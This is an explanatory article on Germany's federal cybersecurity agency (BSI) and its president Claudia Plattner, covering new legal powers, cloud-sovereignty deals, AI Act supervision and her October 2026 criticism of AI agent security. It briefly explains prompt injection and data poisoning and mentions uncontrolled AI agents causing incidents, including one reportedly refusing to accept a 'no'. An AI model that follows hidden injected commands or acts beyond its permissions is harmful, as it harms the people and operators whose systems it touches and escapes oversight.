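- **Scanning for known flaws.** The BSI could check only a limited group of systems, mainly those of federal bodies, critical infrastructure and large digital services. It wanted to check every internet address in Germany, as it said most European states already allow, and to have internet providers warn the owners. Attackers scan all these addresses anyway.
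- **Finding dormant malware.** Some state attackers install malicious software and leave it inactive until a crisis, when they can use it for sabotage. The BSI wanted to search the internet for the servers behind such attacks. It could use its knowledge of attackers only inside government networks.
- **Giving orders to providers.** Its powers covered telecoms companies with more than 100,000 customers, but not regional internet providers or universities. It also wanted permission to send clean-up commands to infected machines itself.
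- **Checking energy companies.** The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates energy and telecoms networks, would alone review every two years whether the sector's security rules were up to date. The BSI wanted the right to start an update, make spot checks and order operators to fix defects.

One request in the annex concerns the old dispute about the BSI's independence. The agency reported that people who discover security flaws often worry that it might withhold the flaws or that they themselves might be prosecuted. It asked parliament to require by law that every flaw reported to the BSI go through a transparent disclosure process, and to bar its supervisors from giving it instructions when it informs a manufacturer. This is narrower than the independence D64 wants, but it addresses the same suspicion. It also goes further than Plattner did at her inauguration, when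 she left the final judgment to the ministry.

The Bundestag passed the law on 13 November 2025, five weeks after the statement, and it took effect on 6 December. It thoroughly revised and extended the act that governs the BSI, as the law firm SZA explains in *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Bereich Cybersicherheit* (2026). The law also gave the BSI wider supervision of companies. Plattner now holds the title of CISO Bund, as the BSI had wanted. The role is mainly to coordinate and monitor, since even the BSI's own proposal would have left each ministry responsible for its own security. The BSI had suggested leaving the requests in the annex for later laws.

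One of these was the German law implementing the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers of connected products to design them securely and supply updates. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and the full rules apply from December 2027. Of the 141 new BSI posts in the German bill, 95 were due in 2026, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The Bundestag paper on the bill also lists one-off costs of 10 million euros, mainly for a test environment, and annual costs of 8.1 million euros, mainly for outside contractors.

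### Dependence on foreign clouds

In the summer of 2025 Plattner warned that Germany would rely on non-European cloud and AI technology for years because US companies had such a lead in investment. She called it "unrealistic" that Germany could do everything itself in the short term, and the news agency dpa reported that digital sovereignty was out of reach for the time being. In a second interview with dpa, she rejected the idea that the BSI considered Europe's digital sovereignty unattainable: "I never said that." Her objection is fair when applied to headlines that dropped the time limit, such as Particle.news' *BSI Declares Germany's Digital Sovereignty Unattainable, Urges Technical Controls*, but dpa's report kept the limit and was close to what she had said.

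Her position has two parts, which heise online's *Digital dependency* sets out. The BSI supports European providers so that alternatives exist. Because the state and companies will go on using American products in the meantime, it also looks for technical controls that make this safe. It had several projects under way in late 2025:

| Partner | Subject of the work | Results expected |
|---|---|---|
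| Ionos (Germany) | Cloud for the federal government's IT service centre | First quarter of 2026 |
| StackIT (Germany) | Joint development of sovereign cloud services | More concrete plans in early 2026 |
| Google | Whether and how agencies could use its cloud with encryption | 2026 |
| Amazon Web Services | How to apply the standards and checks for local data centres to the cloud | First results in 2026 |
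| Microsoft and Delos | Trial of Microsoft's Azure cloud on infrastructure outside Microsoft | End of 2026 |

The Ionos system is the most cut off from foreign influence. It runs in the federal government's own data centres with no connection to outside networks. StackIT belongs to the retail group behind the supermarkets Lidl and Kaufland. The BSI also works on security standards for open-source software and helps with openDesk, an alternative to Microsoft's office programs.

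The February 2025 agreement with Google drew criticism from the German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik), which pointed to the US Cloud Act. This law lets American authorities require American companies to hand over data they control, even if the servers are in Germany. Encryption can help if only the customer holds the key, because the company could then hand over only unreadable data. This works well for stored files but is harder when the cloud has to process the data, because software normally needs to decrypt it first.

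Encryption also doesn't protect against US sanctions. A US president could use them to forbid American companies to serve a country, and its authorities would then lose their systems even if nobody had read their data. Heise online asked Plattner whether her agreements were making the dependence permanent. "On the contrary," she replied. She said that working with the large providers gives the BSI a "profound technical understanding" of their services, which it needs to prepare for moving away from them. Combined with uniform security requirements and systems that work together, she said, this would make it quick and efficient to change providers.

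Her argument is reasonable about planning, since nobody can plan an exit from a system they do not understand. But "quick" is optimistic, given that DB Systel, where she was CIO, took years to move its applications into the cloud even with the willing help of its new supplier. An agency leaving under sanctions would also need another system to move to, so the agreements with American companies would help it only if the European half of her strategy succeeds.

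Achim Weiß, the chief executive of Ionos, told heise online that Germany is less dependent on the Americans than it was ten years ago. He did not dispute that European services are still far from able to replace everything, but he thought they were good enough for medium-sized firms' normal needs. He wants common technical standards and wants public authorities to require them when they buy. This would benefit his company, but also any customer who later wants to switch providers. According to heise online, the BSI faces a further difficulty because Chinese companies will probably ask for the same treatment if it approves American companies' cloud services.

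### The BSI's work on AI

Plattner addressed AI from the start of her presidency. When she first presented the BSI's annual status report, she called for faster action to reduce the risks of AI, according to *BSI sees major threat from cybercrime*. AI was also the main theme of the 2023 magazine, which had articles on the risks of large language models and on "crash tests" for AI in vehicles.

Her slides of April 2024 divide the work of the BSI's AI competence centre into five lines:

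- **Security through AI:** using AI to prevent, detect and respond to attacks.
- **Security for AI:** studying new threats to AI systems themselves and developing countermeasures.
- **Attacks by AI:** following attack methods that AI controls or supports.
- **Norms and standards:** developing criteria, methods and tools for testing whether an AI system is secure and trustworthy.
- **Consumer protection:** promoting safe AI in consumer products and helping people to judge such systems.

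The second line includes a weakness called prompt injection. A language model treats the text it reads and the instructions it gets as the same kind of input, so an attacker can hide a command in a document or email and the model may follow it. The slides also mention poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from.

Plattner described the steps of a ransomware attack to show how AI helps criminals. Programming assistants let them write malicious code faster and with less knowledge. AI finds and exploits flaws faster, writes convincing personal messages in any language, and sorts the stolen data. It can also guide victims through paying the ransom in cryptocurrency. She concluded that AI makes attackers faster and lets them attack more people at once, that they were already using it, and that defenders should take advantage of the same gains. In 2025, the BSI advised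 companies to keep security-relevant data out of public AI services and to use corporate accounts with strict privacy settings.

In all of these examples, a human criminal is in charge. The slides list "context-based execution of actions" as just one use of language models, alongside translation and text correction. Two and a half years later, this use was her main concern.

### Who supervises AI in Germany?

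The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk and places duties on those who build or use them, and each member state must name the authorities that enforce it. Martini and Botta (2024), in a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, examined four existing authorities that could do this, including the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur. In the summer of 2025 the government had still not divided the work between the two, and the BSI was calling for a quick decision.

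The Bundesnetzagentur got the main role. Germany's implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), makes it the supervisor except where the law names another authority, such as the financial regulator BaFin for banks and insurers. It also receives complaints and acts as the national contact point (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The law took effect on 29 July 2026.

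One of the BSI's two smaller jobs is to act as the "notifying authority" for high-risk AI systems that use biometrics, such as facial recognition. It authorises the bodies that check these systems, while Germany's national accreditation body assesses and monitors those bodies. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), a law firm's overview, gives the BSI this role for high-risk AI systems in general, which is broader than the text of the law.

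The BSI's other job is cybersecurity. If it suspects that a high-risk AI system violates the Act's security requirements, it informs the responsible supervisor, which decides whether to act. The AI law does not let the BSI take action against an unsafe system itself. The BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur jointly write the specifications for testing these requirements, with separate arrangements for finance. The BSI also contributes to European guidelines and standards.

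The BSI formally holds both jobs only until Germany names a supervisor for the Cyber Resilience Act, and that supervisor then takes them over. The government intends to name the BSI, so the BSI will probably keep both jobs.

There is no firm evidence that Plattner sought the Bundesnetzagentur's role. In its March statement on the bill (BSI, 2026), the agency expressly welcomed the bill and supported the idea of cybersecurity as the foundation of trustworthy AI. A subordinate agency has good reason to be polite about a government bill, but the BSI had openly criticised the NIS2 bill five months earlier, so its approval was probably more than politeness.

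In June 2026 the German government's security council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided to found an AI safety institute to analyse what modern models can do and what risks they pose. The BSI had done this work until then, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The institute started work in Berlin at the end of August, according to *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). At first it is to be a virtual organisation involving the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, adhocnews reports, so the BSI keeps a share of the work.

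### The October 2026 interview

Plattner made her sharpest public criticism of the AI industry in an interview with the news magazine Der Spiegel. Unternehmen-Heute's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*, a news agency report of 22 October 2026, summarises the interview. She said AI makers pay far too little attention to the security of their systems and lack the commitment and seriousness to prevent problems. She said this applied to "all large providers, in the USA as in China".

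She was talking mainly about AI agents, which act in computer systems to carry out tasks with little or no human direction. New security incidents caused by uncontrolled agents kept coming to light, she said, and nobody could be satisfied with that. She added that the makers had to prevent such attacks more effectively because the agents were their products, and that questions of liability could arise if they did not.

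Plattner wants regulation that goes beyond voluntary commitments and promises of greater care. She thinks the usual political instruments are inadequate and that the rules have to start from the technology. For any AI agent, they should establish what kind of AI it is, who owns it, who gave it its task and what it may do. She also wants a body to check that everyone complies. She does not expect the problems caused by agents acting on their own or by people misusing AI to fade soon. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* (2026) leads with her forecast of "turbulent times".

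Her questions about ownership and instructions matter in practice because the operator of a website or database that an agent has entered may see only a series of requests, with no sign of who is behind them. If agents had to carry a verifiable identity, the operator could trace the owner and refuse anything outside the agent's permissions. This would work best for agents that go wrong while working for a law-abiding company. A criminal who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer would leave the identity out, so the misuse Plattner also warns about would need other defences.

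In the published summary, she did not say which body should do the checking. At present the Bundesnetzagentur, not the BSI, leads on AI systems in Germany, and the European Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models, including the large American and Chinese providers she criticised. Her proposals would therefore need action in Brussels. She has said since her inauguration that the BSI can achieve most there.

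The agency report names no specific incident. One case people in Germany were discussing at the time was the "Medicare incident". The trade magazine *manage it* examined what the incident meant for German public administration in *»Ein KI-Agent akzeptiert kein Nein«* ("An AI agent doesn't accept a no") on 27 September, less than four weeks before the interview. Plattner may have had it in mind, but her reported remarks don't refer to it.

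Neither the large AI companies nor the federal government appears to have answered her publicly. The nearest thing to support came from TÜV, Germany's technical inspection organisations. *Frontier-KI*, published in *manage it*, reports that on 3 November they called for independent tests of the most advanced AI rather than trust in the manufacturers. They were not responding to Plattner, and they would gain from such a rule because testing is their business.
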